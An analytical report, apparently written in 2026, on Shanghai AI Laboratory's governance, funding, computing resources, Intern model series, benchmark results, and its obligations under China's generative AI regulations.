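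Zhou described a second route for new ideas, a "frontier exploration centre" (前沿探索中心). Young researchers can propose ideas that most of their colleagues doubt, without a long application, as long as they explain what is new. The centre gives successful applicants extra computing power and staff to pursue the idea outside the laboratory's main tasks. A successful project can become a main task or move towards commercial use. Zhou also counted a proven dead end as a success, because it saves other researchers from trying the same thing. He cited a doctoral student whose idea won support and who now leads a larger team than some senior researchers do, while holding the rank of trainee researcher.

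By Zhou's account, a young researcher first makes a proposal, which then receives extra computing power. If the idea works, someone promotes it to a main task, but Zhou did not say who, and that step matters most for the laboratory's priorities. He announced the laboratory's main direction to Huang in the same week that he told Fan and Jiang about the committees. Both statements can be true if the director sets the overall goal and the committees choose projects within their fields. In that case, the committees have much more influence over how the laboratory pursues AI for science than over whether it does.

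There is little independent evidence for the committees. Fan and Jiang attribute the whole description to Zhou, and they do not quote a committee member or name the student. Zhou's account is plausible, though, because the Shanghai Innovation Institute runs something similar. Staff and students there propose their own projects and receive support for three to six months. Teams whose projects stall can improve them and apply again. Ding said that a project backed by eight of ten reviewers may be passed over, since so much agreement means that many people are already working on it, while one that only two reviewers like may get a closer look.

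The similarity is also a reason for caution. Zhou described the centre as a home for "non-consensus" (非共识) ideas, and the same word appears in the city's report of Chen's visit to the Innovation Institute, which had held a conference on "non-consensus innovation". Officials in Shanghai currently favour talk of young people, risk and unpopular ideas. The laboratory may have adopted the same reforms as its neighbour, or Zhou may have described a modest scheme in the language that officials reward. Minutes of a committee meeting, a list of members or an account from a researcher who had lost a funding decision would help to show which happened.

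Zhou's admiration for Thomas Edison as a research manager suggests a more centralised style. In his September speech, he praised Edison for inventing a way of organising invention at his Menlo Park laboratory, where experts from several disciplines ran systematic experiments in parallel. Zhou argued that the light bulb was only a by-product of that system. Menlo Park was highly collaborative, but Edison chose most of the problems.

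### Second jobs and what they are worth

Zhou holds several other positions, of which his Tsinghua professorship is probably the most valuable to him. He holds an endowed chair, has tenure in the Department of Electronic Engineering and directs a research centre on how people and AI systems work together, according to another Tsinghua University profile. He had the chair before he joined the laboratory. If the city removed him as director, he would still have a salary, students and a research group, so he is freer to disagree with Shanghai officials than a director with no other post would be. But Tsinghua is a state university with a Party committee, and the chair would protect him much less in a dispute with the central government.

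His reputation abroad also gives him some standing of his own. He is a fellow of the IEEE, the international engineering society, and spent 14 years at IBM. If the state wants foreign researchers to take its laboratory seriously, dismissing him publicly would hurt that effort. *Bowen Zhou*, a page by his research group TsinghuaC3I, lists a State Council special allowance, a central government award for distinguished experts. The award shows that officials approve of him, but it gives them little leverage over him because he already holds it.

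His seats on government committees are more likely to constrain him. The CV lists him as vice-chairman of the AI standardisation committee of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and as a member of an education ministry committee. The first seat lets him help write the rules that Chinese AI companies and his own laboratory will follow. But the ministry presumably chooses the committee's members, so he would risk his place if he publicly criticised its AI policy. The CV lists no seat in a legislature or Party body.

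Frontis.ai is the hardest to judge because the available sources don't show how many shares Zhou owns or whether he helps manage the company. His CV lists him as its founder from December 2021 to the present, and his research group's page still gave him that title in 2026. A large stake would make him less dependent on his salary as director, but it would also give him a private interest in the laboratory's choices, since a start-up could profit from the models and tools the laboratory releases, and a company in China needs the goodwill of regulators. Whether Frontis.ai does any business with the laboratory is unconfirmed.

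Tang's conflict of interest was plainer. He was the laboratory's director and SenseTime's largest shareholder when the company joined the laboratory in announcing the first Intern model in 2021. His wealth made him far less dependent on the city than a career official would have been, but it also tied the laboratory to SenseTime's fortunes through him. That personal tie ended with his death.

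## Where its money and computing power come from

Shanghai's government is the laboratory's main known funder. Evidence for other sources comes mostly from city budgets and funding rules, which rarely name the laboratory. The laboratory may still train models on SenseTime's computers after Tang's death, but this is hard to check because neither its total income nor the amount it receives from any single funder is public.

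### The city budget

In its *2026 departmental budget* (上海市2026年市级部门预算), STCSM plans to spend 7.58 billion yuan, including 6.26 billion from the city treasury. The budget covers 27 bodies, including the city's science museum, a microchip design centre and an institute for science policy, but not the laboratory or the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Innovation Center, the laboratory's probable legal entity.

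This weakens the case that STCSM sponsors the Innovation Center, because a Chinese department's budget normally includes the public institutions it sponsors. The city government, another department or a district seems at least as likely to be the sponsor. Secrecy is another possible explanation, since Chinese budget law exempts state secrets from publication and the laboratory may have national tasks.

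Shanghai's centre for brain science (上海脑科学与类脑研究中心) is also a new-type institution and STCSM funds it in full, so the laboratory's status does not explain its absence from STCSM's budget. The centre publishes its own annual budget, and STCSM lists the centre's projects one by one. For example, the centre's brain atlas platform receives 3 million yuan in 2026 and should spend 10% of it in the first quarter and 40% in the second. If STCSM financed the laboratory in the same way, anyone could look up its planned quarterly spending on a model or a database.

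The laboratory could still receive project funding through STCSM. Projects account for 6.69 billion yuan of the 2026 budget. The largest research lines are "high-technology research" (1.66 billion) and "special technology foundations" (1.26 billion). STCSM does not name the recipients, so either line could include a large grant to the laboratory.

The laboratory's funding could also come from outside STCSM's budget. All levels of government in Shanghai together spent 67.05 billion yuan on science and technology in 2025, according to the city finance bureau's *Report on the 2025 Budget and the 2026 Draft Budget* (关于上海市2025年预算执行情况和2026年预算草案的报告, 2026). That is about eleven times what the city budgeted for STCSM that year. The bureau promises support for "high-level" new-type institutions in both years, but again names none.

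Shanghai's government drafts the city budget, and the municipal People's Congress approves it once a year, most recently on 7 February 2026. The congress may have approved the laboratory's money as part of a larger total, without a separate figure for it.

### Long-term funds

Shanghai has separate long-term funding for new-type institutions with strategic tasks and for national laboratories. It is uncertain whether the laboratory receives either.

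In its report for 2024, STCSM promised new-type institutions "long-cycle" funding but did not specify the number of years or the amount. The same passage describes the progress of several institutions, including the Shanghai Academy of AI for Science and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which studies AI theory and reinforcement learning. It does not mention the laboratory, although it is probably the best-known AI institute in the city.

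National laboratories receive "local matching funds" from the city alongside money from the central government. STCSM lets the laboratories decide how to spend the city's funds, and reports that work on their permanent buildings sped up in 2025. The finance bureau says the city increased its matching funds for the three national laboratories that year. If Pujiang Laboratory is one of the three and shares its staff with Shanghai AI Laboratory, the shared researchers would benefit from both city and central funding.

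This is more likely because STCSM reports that the national laboratories in Shanghai have led new research alliances in brain-computer interfaces, drug discovery and AI for science. AI for science is Zhou's declared priority, so a national laboratory leading an alliance in that field could well be Pujiang Laboratory. That would also explain why STCSM left the laboratory out of its passage on new-type institutions.

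The evidence is still weak. The 2024 passage may just be a selection of that year's news, and other Shanghai institutions also work on AI for science. The matching funds probably reach the laboratory's staff, but no published document links the funds to the laboratory by name.

### National projects and city grants

A Shanghai institution can receive national money without being a national laboratory. The brain science centre, for example, has an international cooperation project from the Ministry of Science and Technology. It also has a "directed task" to map the connections between nerve cells in macaques, under the national brain research programme that began in 2021. Officials choose who receives a directed task without an open competition, and the institution must deliver a defined result. The laboratory is an obvious candidate for similar tasks in AI, but no published document confirms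 that it has received one.

City research grants follow the *Measures for the Management of Special Funds for Research Projects* (上海市财政科研项目专项经费管理办法). Officials can select recipients by open competition or directed selection. Recipients must account for each grant separately, spend it only on the approved purpose and accept checks on the results. The rules also cover any other innovation work the city's Party committee and government choose to support, so city leaders could fund the laboratory without a competition.

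The city often pays in instalments. At the Shanghai Academy of Sciences, another body in STCSM's budget, a project goes through a panel of seven experts, a leadership group and the academy's Party committee. The academy then pays 80% at the start and 20% after the project passes its final review. The laboratory's own grants may have different terms, but funders commonly make a final payment depend on a review to keep some control.

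### The laboratory as a grant-maker

The clearest official evidence linking the laboratory to city money concerns grants to others. On 30 April 2025, STCSM and the laboratory published a call for research on large AI models, the *Guide to the 2025 Special Programme for Basic Research on General-Purpose AI Models* (关于发布2025年上海市“通用人工智能大模型”基础研究专项指南（第一批）的通知, 2025). STCSM wrote that it wanted to make better use of the laboratory as an innovation platform.

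The call had nine technical topics, including robots that teach themselves skills, models that improve through use, and AI agents that can plan long tasks. One topic, detecting AI-generated content and tracing it to the model that made it, directly concerned safety. Up to two projects in each topic could receive 500,000 yuan each for one year. Up to three further projects, at no more than 250,000 yuan each, would study whether the programme's management worked. The best project in each technical topic could then receive another 1 million yuan, and the best management study another 250,000 yuan. If STCSM and the laboratory awarded every grant, the programme would cost 19 million yuan, or about 0.3% of the city's 2025 appropriation for STCSM.

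The laboratory has considerable power over these grants. Applicants had to bring five printed copies to its office, as it didn't accept post or couriers. After the review, the laboratory negotiates each project's results, targets and tests with the winning team, which loses the grant if they cannot agree. Budgets must follow the laboratory's own rules for "basic research special funds".

Those rules suggest that the laboratory manages city money for basic research and distributes part of it. If so, it not only receives public funds but also has some influence as a funder over Shanghai's universities and companies. The call does not specify how much money is in the fund or whether the laboratory can keep any of it for its own research.

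### Districts, companies and investment funds

Applicants delivered their forms to an office in the International Media Port on Longwen Road, in Xuhui District. The *14th Five-Year Plan for the AI Industry* (上海市人工智能产业发展“十四五”规划, 2021), from the city's economy and information technology commission (SHEITC), lists Xuhui's riverside as one of four areas where the city wants AI companies to cluster. The commission also wanted the city and its districts to increase and better coordinate their special funds for AI.

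It is unconfirmed whether the laboratory pays full rent or receives any subsidy from Xuhui district. Xuhui is trying to build an AI cluster, so it has good reason to offer a famous laboratory cheap offices or help with equipment and staff housing. The district government would decide on such support and would probably require the laboratory to stay in Xuhui.

In the same plan, SHEITC placed the laboratory under "national-level innovation platforms" and promised to push universities, research institutes and companies to invest more in the city's major AI platforms. How much they have paid the laboratory since then is not public. In an ordinary research contract, a company would choose the problem and fund the project for its duration, and the contract would settle who owned the results. Such contracts are rarely public unless one side announces them.

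Contract income can be significant for a Shanghai public institution, but it seldom seems to replace government money. The 27 bodies in STCSM's 2026 budget expect about 1 billion yuan from professional services, or 13% of their total income. The microchip design centre is officially self-financing, but it asked the city for 2 million yuan to maintain its testing and design platforms. The laboratory gives away many of its models and tools, so it probably has less to sell than a company with similar staff.

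LabIndex's *PJLab*, another profile in that unsigned directory, describes the laboratory as "heavily subsidized by the Shanghai AI Pilot Fund", which is probably one of the city's investment funds. China Daily's *Global AI leader pioneers latest practices* presents a similar one, the Shanghai AI Industry Investment Fund, as help for companies. That fund began with 10 billion yuan and was expected to grow to 100 billion or more. The finance bureau says that government investment funds normally buy shares, and a public institution has no shares to sell. Such a fund could invest in a start-up that came out of the laboratory, but it could not easily subsidise the laboratory itself.

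### The claim of 5 to 8 billion yuan a year

LabIndex also estimates the laboratory's annual budget at 5 to 8 billion yuan ($700 million to $1.1 billion). It gives no source or method, and no earlier origin for the figure is known, so the estimate should not be repeated as fact. The same short profile wrongly names Yu Qiao as director, a post Zhou has held since 2024, and wrongly treats the Shanghai Academy of AI for Science as part of the laboratory.

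A budget of 5 to 8 billion yuan would also be very large for Shanghai. Even the lower end is more than nine-tenths of the city money that STCSM plans to spend on projects in 2026. Most of the laboratory's money would therefore have to come from elsewhere, such as the central government or another part of the city budget. That is possible, because such a budget would be 7% to 12% of all that Shanghai's governments spent on science in 2025.

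The laboratory's budget cannot be estimated. A proper estimate would add staff costs to the cost of its AI chips, but the laboratory has published neither its headcount nor the size of its clusters. Its salaries are not public either, and they are hard to guess from civil-service scales because the laboratory can set pay at market rates.

LabIndex's numbers can still be compared with each other. LabIndex claims that the laboratory has more than 30,000 accelerators, the specialised chips that train AI models. For a local price, the calculation below uses a 2025 ShanghaiTech University tender for the third phase of an AI computing platform, which set a ceiling of 40 million yuan for 31 servers and supporting equipment. It assumes eight accelerators per server, which is usual for training machines but not confirmed for this purchase.

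| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Price of one accelerator | 40 million yuan ÷ 31 servers ÷ 8 | about 161,000 yuan |
| Price of the whole cluster | 30,000 accelerators (LabIndex, unsupported) | 4.84 billion yuan |
| Yearly cost of hardware | Replacement after five years | 0.97 billion yuan |
| Yearly cost of electricity | 1 kilowatt per accelerator, running constantly, at 0.7 yuan per kilowatt-hour | 0.18 billion yuan |
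| Left for everything else | 5 to 8 billion yuan (LabIndex, unsupported) minus hardware and electricity | 3.85 to 6.85 billion yuan |
| Staff this could pay for | 1 million yuan per person, including overheads | 3,850 to 6,850 people |

LabIndex's budget figure therefore looks too high for the cluster it lists, unless the laboratory employs several thousand highly paid people. Buying the whole cluster in one year could explain the figure, since the hardware alone would cost almost 5 billion yuan. If the laboratory's chips cost twice as much as ShanghaiTech's, the yearly hardware cost would rise to 1.9 billion yuan, but that would still leave at least 2.9 billion for everything else. The budget and cluster figures could also both be wrong.

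### Clusters, tenders and the shared platform

LabIndex lists the 30,000 accelerators as a cluster dedicated to the laboratory in Lingang, a development zone in south-east Shanghai. SenseTime opened a large AI computing centre in Lingang in 2022, so LabIndex may have attributed SenseTime's machines to the laboratory. LabIndex also says that the laboratory uses SenseCore, SenseTime's computing service, for large-scale training. This is plausible, given how closely the laboratory and SenseTime worked together under Tang, but the terms are unknown. SenseTime might charge a market or discounted price, or provide computing in return for a share in the research.

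Tender documents would be the best evidence of what the laboratory owns. The ShanghaiTech tender lists the buyer, the number of servers, the maximum price and a requirement to finish installation within 30 days of signing the contract. A similar tender from the Innovation Center would probably show which chips the laboratory has and what they cost, but none is known. The servers are unlikely to be in STCSM's 2026 budget, because STCSM's 27 bodies plan to buy no equipment costing 1 million yuan or more per item, and ShanghaiTech's servers averaged 1.3 million yuan, including supporting equipment. If the laboratory rents its computing power, it may never have needed to publish a tender for servers.

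In March 2026 the laboratory launched a platform for sharing other organisations' computers. GMT8 Press's *Shanghai launches super-intelligent integration computing power platform and scientific intelligence database* (2026) calls it the "Super Intelligence Fusion Computing Platform", a literal translation of a Chinese term for combining supercomputers with AI clusters. The laboratory built it with unnamed partners because computing power was scattered across many sites.

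The platform is probably closely related to DeepLink, the job-scheduling system that Outlook Weekly described. It could give the laboratory access to far more computing power than the laboratory owns. The amount depends on the partners, but the launch report does not include their names, the number of chips or the rules for access. Unless the partners made long-term commitments, they could take their machines back when they needed them.

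The platform also fits an earlier policy, SHEITC's 2021 plan. SHEITC wanted the city to build public computing platforms for AI and to share computing power and data with neighbouring provinces. It also wanted these platforms to use Chinese AI chips because, it acknowledged, China's basic hardware and software were behind the world's best.

### Chinese chips and export controls

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later it extended the restrictions to the slower versions that Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers, and it has changed the rules several times since. These controls limit which chips anyone in China can legally buy, so they affect the laboratory whether or not the United States targets it specifically.

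American export controls affect a laboratory like this one gradually. It can keep using the chips it already has, but it cannot freely replace them with the newest models, and it has to compete with China's largest technology companies for the chips still available. Chinese accelerators such as Huawei's Ascend are the main alternative. Switching to them takes engineering work, because developers wrote much of the world's AI software for Nvidia's chips. Chinese accelerators are also in limited supply, since American rules make it harder for Chinese factories to buy the equipment that produces advanced chips.

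This scarcity may help explain the shared platform. Training one very large model requires thousands of chips that exchange data constantly, so scattered machines of different types are poorly suited to it. Many scientific jobs are smaller and can run separately. A chemist testing 10,000 molecules, for example, can send 1,000 to each of ten sites. A laboratory short of top-end chips would therefore find AI for science easier to expand than frontier language models. Zhou did not give this reason for his priority, and the laboratory still trains large models, so it is at most a partial explanation.

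The types and proportions of chips the laboratory uses are unconfirmed. The city has an interest in moving the laboratory to Chinese hardware and could make this a condition of funding for new clusters. That would slow some of the laboratory's work at first but make it less vulnerable to US government decisions.

### What funders can control

The city's strongest financial influence over the laboratory is probably its power to renew funding. Most projects in STCSM's budget run for a single calendar year, and a laboratory with a large payroll cannot go long without new money. Any long-cycle funding it receives would reduce this pressure. A centre under STCSM also reviews national laboratories' commissioned tasks at the proposal stage, partway through and at the end. The laboratory's staff probably go through these reviews if they work as Pujiang Laboratory.

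The laboratory's freedom to start work without permission depends partly on its mix of funding, which is as unclear as the total. Under the city's rules, a grant for a materials database cannot be spent on a study of AI risk. A director has much more freedom with money that national laboratories can spend at their own discretion, and could also have more with income from companies, depending on the contract.

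Earmarking matters less for cheap research. Writing safety questions and testing existing models on them costs little compared with training a large model, so the laboratory could probably pay for it from general funds even if no funder had asked for it. Earmarking affects safety research more when it needs large training runs, because someone has to approve the computing.

Access to computing is the hardest of these to replace. A laboratory that loses a grant can look for another funder, but export controls keep it from simply buying the best chips with the new money. If it depends on machines owned by the city, SenseTime or the partners in its shared platform, the owners can delay its jobs or give other users priority. They could do this without a vote in the People's Congress or a formal budget cut, and outsiders would be unlikely to find out.

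## The Intern models and the partners behind them

The laboratory announced its first Intern model in November 2021 with SenseTime, Tsinghua University, CUHK and Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Its newest models, the Intern-S2 series of 2026, carry only the laboratory's name. But university students and at least one SenseTime co-founder still work with the laboratory, and part of the series was developed from an Alibaba model.

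### From the first Intern model to Intern-S2

The five founding partners kept developing the model together, and in March 2023 they released Intern 2.5, which handles images and text. Leiphone's headline presented it as a SenseTime release, and Leiphone called it the largest and strongest model of its kind in the open-source community. The article mentioned the laboratory further down, as one of the five developers.

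Three months later the laboratory, SenseTime and several universities announced InternLM, a series of language models. Conghui He's staff page at OpenDataLab, the laboratory's data team, lists versions with 7 billion and 20 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. A separate series, InternVL, interprets images as well as text. One version, InternVL3.5, has 241 billion parameters.

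In 2025 the laboratory turned to models for scientists with Intern-S1. Intern-S1-Pro followed in March 2026 with a trillion parameters, four times as many as Intern-S1. The technical report *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) describes how the team enlarged Intern-S1 instead of starting again. Intern-S1 is a "mixture of experts", a model with many sub-networks, or experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each fragment of text. The team expanded Intern-S1's experts into a larger pool, sorted them into groups and made the router choose from every group. It also gave each group some of the experts that Intern-S1 had relied on most. In a trial on a smaller model, this version slightly outperformed the original, while a version that did not spread the most-used experts across the groups lost more than 20 points. The team then trained the enlarged model on 6 trillion tokens (words or parts of words,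 and their equivalents for images).

The laboratory then went back to smaller models. It publishes them on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, through an account called InternLM. InternLM's *Intern-S2-Preview* describes a model with 35 billion parameters and claims that it matches the trillion-parameter Intern-S1-Pro on several core scientific tasks. The main model in the series has 397 billion parameters, and its technical report, also titled *Intern-S2-Preview*, dates from August 2026.

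The team first trained the model to predict what came next in images of scientific pages, so that it could learn from figures and layout that text extraction loses. After training it to follow instructions, the team made two specialists from the same starting point, one trained on reasoning problems with checkable answers and the other on long tasks with software tools. Finally, the team trained a single model to imitate whichever specialist suited the question.

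Scientists can use the models through Duanyan, the research platform the laboratory launched in July 2026. Zhou presented it as a full upgrade of a 2025 platform, according to TV Santiago (2026), a Cuban broadcaster. That platform was Intern-Discovery. *上海AI实验室发布十项“AI科学”里程碑成果 涉及量子计算等多个领域* (宋, 2026) lists ten results the laboratory announced with outside institutes and companies at WAIC in July 2025. They include a crop-breeding model and a method of arranging atoms for quantum computers, which the laboratory developed with the University of Science and Technology of China and Hefei Laboratory.

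In October 2026 the state-run Global Times reported, in *Chinese scientists use homegrown LLM to solve world-class math problem*, that a team led by Xu Disheng, a professor at Greater Bay University in Guangdong, had used Intern-S2 to prove the three-dimensional Ghys conjecture. The conjecture, which the French mathematician Étienne Ghys proposed in 1995, concerns whether the behaviour of a chaotic system determines its geometric type. The model searched the literature, split the problem into parts and explored several lines of proof at once, while the mathematicians chose which to pursue.

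Two teams at Peking University formally verified the proof, using software to check its logical steps. This is good evidence that the proof is correct, but it doesn't show how much of it came from the model. Xu is also a visiting scholar at the laboratory, so everyone describing the model's contribution has some interest in it.

### How Intern-S2 compares with other open models

The Intern-S2 team compared its 397-billion-parameter model with four open models from Chinese companies: Alibaba's Qwen3.5, DeepSeek-V4, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 and Zhipu's GLM-5.2. Intern-S2 had the best score of the five on 13 of the 25 tests in the two main tables, though DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.2 have no scores on the six tests that use images. Intern-S2 led on none of the eight tests of "agentic" work, in which a model carries out long tasks with software tools. GLM-5.2 had the best score of the five on seven of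 them.

| Test | What the model has to do | Intern-S2 | Best of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP20 (the laboratory's internal set) | Predict the structure of crystals | 67.88 | 8.40 (Kimi K2.7) |
| Biology-Instructions | Interpret DNA, RNA and protein sequences | 56.92 | 9.14 (DeepSeek-V4) |
| MolecularIQ | Reason about the structure of molecules | 61.49 | 60.91 (GLM-5.2) |
| MMLU-Pro | Answer hard general knowledge questions | 89.75 | 87.80 (Qwen3.5) |
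| SWE-Bench Pro | Fix and extend real software | 61.56 | 62.10 (GLM-5.2) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Complete tasks on a command line | 67.42 | 77.90 (GLM-5.2) |
| WildClawBench | Complete long tasks with real tools | 44.68 | 54.20 (GLM-5.2) |

The huge leads at the top of the table probably come from training on similar tasks. MP20 includes 27,136 training examples and 9,046 test questions, and the Intern-S2 team trained its model on scientific generation tasks. A general model that wasn't trained on crystal structures in this format would do badly even if it was good at chemistry. The scores are therefore good evidence that specialised training works, but they do little to show that Intern-S2 is more capable overall.

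Intern-S2 is therefore probably among the best open models for specialised science, but somewhat behind the best for long tasks with tools. Zhipu and Moonshot now have newer models than the ones in this comparison.

### Who made Intern-S2

The title page of the technical report names only the "Intern-S2-Preview Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory". A list between the conclusion and the references names about 125 authors alphabetically, without employers or individual roles. Researchers often thank funders and computing centres in that part of a paper, but the main text does not mention a grant or a computing provider. The city probably paid for most of the work, since it is the laboratory's main known funder, but the technical report does not confirm this.

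The team calls its chips GPUs, while Huawei calls its Ascend chips NPUs. That makes it somewhat more likely that the team used Nvidia chips, though some Chinese companies also sell GPUs.

The author list includes Zhou and Dahua Lin, a co-founder of SenseTime and a professor at CUHK. Lin was still a named author in 2026, although by then the title page no longer gave SenseTime a formal role.

Other staff have had similar links. Conghui He, who leads the data team's work, has a laboratory email address and lists earlier employment at WeChat. He also lists a SenseTime team award from 2021 and the company's highest award from 2023. These awards suggest that he worked with SenseTime, probably on a joint team or while holding two positions, though his profile does not confirm either.

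Universities contribute people too. OpenDataLab, one of the laboratory's several teams, lists 15 doctoral students in joint programmes, eight of them with Shanghai Jiao Tong University and three with the University of Science and Technology of China. The others are at Peking University, CUHK, Zhejiang University and East China Normal University. The laboratory as a whole probably has many more. Academics from Peking University and Tsinghua also consult for the team.

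The laboratory created the 35-billion-parameter Intern-S2 by continuing to train Alibaba's Qwen3.5, according to the model's description on Hugging Face. The larger model has 397 billion parameters, the same number as the Qwen3.5 model that the team compares it with, so it probably began the same way. If so, the difference between their scores shows roughly what the laboratory's training added, which was about 2 points on MMLU-Pro but 16 on Terminal-Bench and 18 on SWE-Bench Pro.

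To teach the model coding and command-line work, the laboratory also used about 215,000 practice tasks from seven public collections made by others. The largest, with 80,000 tasks, came from Nvidia.

The laboratory publishes the finished models and presumably owns the changes it made, while Alibaba keeps its rights in the original model under whatever licence it granted. The contracts that divide rights between the laboratory and its staff, students and university partners are not public.

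### What SenseTime and the universities gain

SenseTime sells AI software, models and computing services. Its clearest gain from the Intern models was publicity. The company needed customers and investors, and it got credit in the Intern 2.5 headline for a model that a state laboratory and three universities had helped to build. It also gained access to researchers whose salaries it may not have paid in full, and it may have earned fees for computing.

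SenseTime also took a risk, because competitors could use any model the partners released openly. A company can accept that risk if it makes its money by running models for customers and adapting them to each business. Whether SenseTime still has a contract with the laboratory is unconfirmed.

The universities gain access to large training projects that few could afford alone, and their students gain publications and experience. The 2021 agreement with CUHK has the best-documented terms, which cover recruitment, joint training of young researchers and "sharing of achievements". CUHK did not explain who would own a joint patent or pay for joint work.

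The laboratory has no confirmed spin-off companies. MinerU, the data team's program for converting PDFs into data that AI models can use, would be a plausible basis for one. The team counts more than 300,000 users, and the laboratory used versions of MinerU to prepare training data for Intern-S1-Pro and Intern-S2. Because new-type institutions can reward staff with shares, the researchers involved could benefit from founding such a company.

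### Why the laboratory gives its models away

In *Intern Large Models*, the laboratory promises to "keep open-sourcing" its models and the tools for building and running them. Anyone can download the weights, or learned parameters, but the licences have varied. Companies had to apply for free permission to use the early InternLM weights commercially. The smaller Intern-S2 carries the Apache 2.0 licence, according to the notes for *Intern S2 Preview oQ6 mtp*, a compressed version for Apple computers. Apache 2.0 allows people to change a model and sell products based on it, as long as they keep the licence and copyright notices. The licence for the 397-billion-parameter model is unconfirmed.

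A laboratory with public funding can release its models openly more easily than a company that depends on sales. Open release brings it users, outside testers and a reputation among researchers, all of which help it recruit. The laboratory trains its models with its own program, XTuner, and runs them with another, LMDeploy, so people who adopt an Intern model have a reason to try both.

According to TV Santiago, Zhou said at WAIC in July 2026 that he wanted to combine open models with companies' specialised products so that more businesses would adopt AI. The laboratory would supply a free general model, and companies would adapt it and charge for the result. Shanghai would then get some of the industrial growth it wants from its research spending, even if the laboratory earned nothing.

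National policy also supports openness. Global Times' *China’s latest AI scientific model highlights unique open-source ecosystem* (2026) makes the official case while reporting on another state project, a scientific AI system from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Zhu Yue, a legal scholar at Tongji University, told the newspaper that Chinese open source serves a strategy of becoming technologically self-reliant through cooperation. Open releases are also common in China, where Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu all publish strong open models. Keeping Intern closed would be hard to justify when the laboratory builds on models that Alibaba releases for free.

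Perhaps few people run the largest model themselves. Its Hugging Face page showed 404 downloads in a month, and its weights take up about 400 gigabytes even at one byte per parameter, far more than an ordinary computer's memory. InternLM's *Intern-S2-Preview-397B* therefore also explains how to use the model through the laboratory's own servers.

### The 2023 rules on generative AI

That service brings the laboratory under China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued the rules with six other departments in July 2023, and they took effect that August. They apply to anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China, including through an API, which lets other people's software use a model. Article 2 exempts universities, companies and research institutions that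 develop or use the technology without offering it to the mainland public.

Article 4 requires providers to uphold "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes prosperity, democracy, patriotism and friendship. They must not generate content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, damages the country's image or undermines national unity. The article also bans material such as pornography and the promotion of terrorism.

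Article 17 requires providers of services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. If a model produces illegal content, Article 14 requires the provider to stop the output, remove the content, correct the model by further training or other means, and report the incident.

The laboratory's status as a research institution does not exempt everything it does:

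- It can train and study a model internally without registering it, because the public has no access.
- It needs to comply when it runs a public service. The instructions for Intern-S2 invite users to register on the laboratory's website and create a key for its API, so the research exemption almost certainly does not cover that service.
- Publishing weights is less clear. The laboratory provides a file, and someone else runs it. A company that used the file to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public would be a provider and would have to comply itself.

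Chinese media listed the laboratory's Shusheng model among the first that regulators cleared for public use, at the end of August 2023. Whether the laboratory has registered Intern-S2 separately is unconfirmed.

These rules can affect people who never use the Chinese service. Training two versions costs more than training one, so a developer has a reason to train the public version to meet regulators' requirements and then release the same weights worldwide. The Intern-S2 team included "safety alignment" examples in its instruction training but did not say which requests it taught the model to refuse. A user might notice any restrictions when summarising modern Chinese history, but may never notice them when analysing proteins.

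### Political refusal

It is unclear whether anyone has published a test of political refusal or slant in the Intern models. None of the 25 tests in the Intern-S2 tables measures either.

Chinese regulators have a standard method for testing refusals. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, included it in the technical requirements for generative AI services that it published in 2024. Providers must have at least 500 questions that their model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those sampled. They must have another 500 that it should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5% of these. The questions it should answer must cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a model that avoided every sensitive subject would fail. A model could still pass by giving only the official view.

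Researchers could test Intern-S2 independently by asking both the downloaded weights and the laboratory's API the same political questions in Chinese and English. If only the API refused, the cause would probably be a filter on the server, while refusals from both would point to training. They should also ask Qwen3.5 the same questions, because a model built on it could have inherited Alibaba's refusals. A slant found only in Intern-S2 would be much better evidence of the laboratory's own choices than one that both models shared.

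### Building models and judging them

The laboratory builds large models, publishes research on their risks, and runs OpenCompass, which ranks such models. Its staff therefore help decide how people measure models that compete with their own.

Some researchers work on both the models and the tests used to evaluate them. Conghui He lists both the InternLM2 technical report and MMBench, a test for models that interpret images, among his publications. WildClawBench, one of the tests in the Intern-S2 comparison, shares at least three authors with Intern-S2, and its leaderboard is hosted under the laboratory's InternLM account. The Intern-S2 team scored the models with OpenCompass and two related programs, but took some results from Artificial Analysis, an outside evaluator.

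The laboratory tests its models partly on its own internal sets, which could distort results without anyone cheating. Researchers who know what a test contains may train on similar problems, or prefer tests that reward what their model does well. Intern-S2 beats every rival, including closed American models, on two of these internal sets, MP20 and ProteinBinder-9. ProteinBinder-9 tests the design of proteins that attach to a chosen target. Outsiders cannot easily check the results on either set unless the laboratory releases the questions and scoring methods.

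Two benchmark results are also evidence of honest measurement. Intern-S2 came third of the six models scored on ObsCrisis-Bench, which tests the analysis of extreme weather and other disasters from satellite images. It came fifth of eight on WildClawBench, behind GLM-5.2, Kimi K2.7 and two American models.

The team also changed the software environment for SWE-Bench Pro so that models could not find the answers in the project's version history. A laboratory that wanted only flattering scores would have had little reason to do this or to publish its weak scores. Building models probably makes its staff better at spotting such tricks, which is the main argument for letting one institution both build and evaluate models.

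The conflict matters most in safety testing. The laboratory's researchers wrote SALAD-Bench, which covers help with biological and chemical weapons, but none of the 25 tests in the Intern-S2 tables measures safety. The omission is notable because the model's makers advertise its skill at designing proteins and generating molecules. The laboratory may have run safety tests privately. At least the smaller model's weights are public, so outside researchers can run SALAD-Bench on it.

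## The work it does for the Chinese state

The laboratory trains large models and writes tests for them, which makes it useful to officials who need technical advice. It works with the state on technical standards, research grants, conferences and talks with foreign AI safety experts. City or national bodies usually set the terms, and the laboratory provides staff, research or tests.

### Technical standards

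A technical standard sets common terms, test methods or minimum requirements. Many Chinese standards are voluntary, but companies have good reason to follow them because regulators and government buyers can refer to them. At WAIC in July 2023, Chinese authorities announced plans for a national standard for large language models. Jiang and Cao's *China to create and implement national standard for large language models* reported that the China Electronic Standardisation Institute, part of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, would be in charge. The institute enlisted Baidu, Huawei, Alibaba and the security company 360 to lead the task force that would write the standard.

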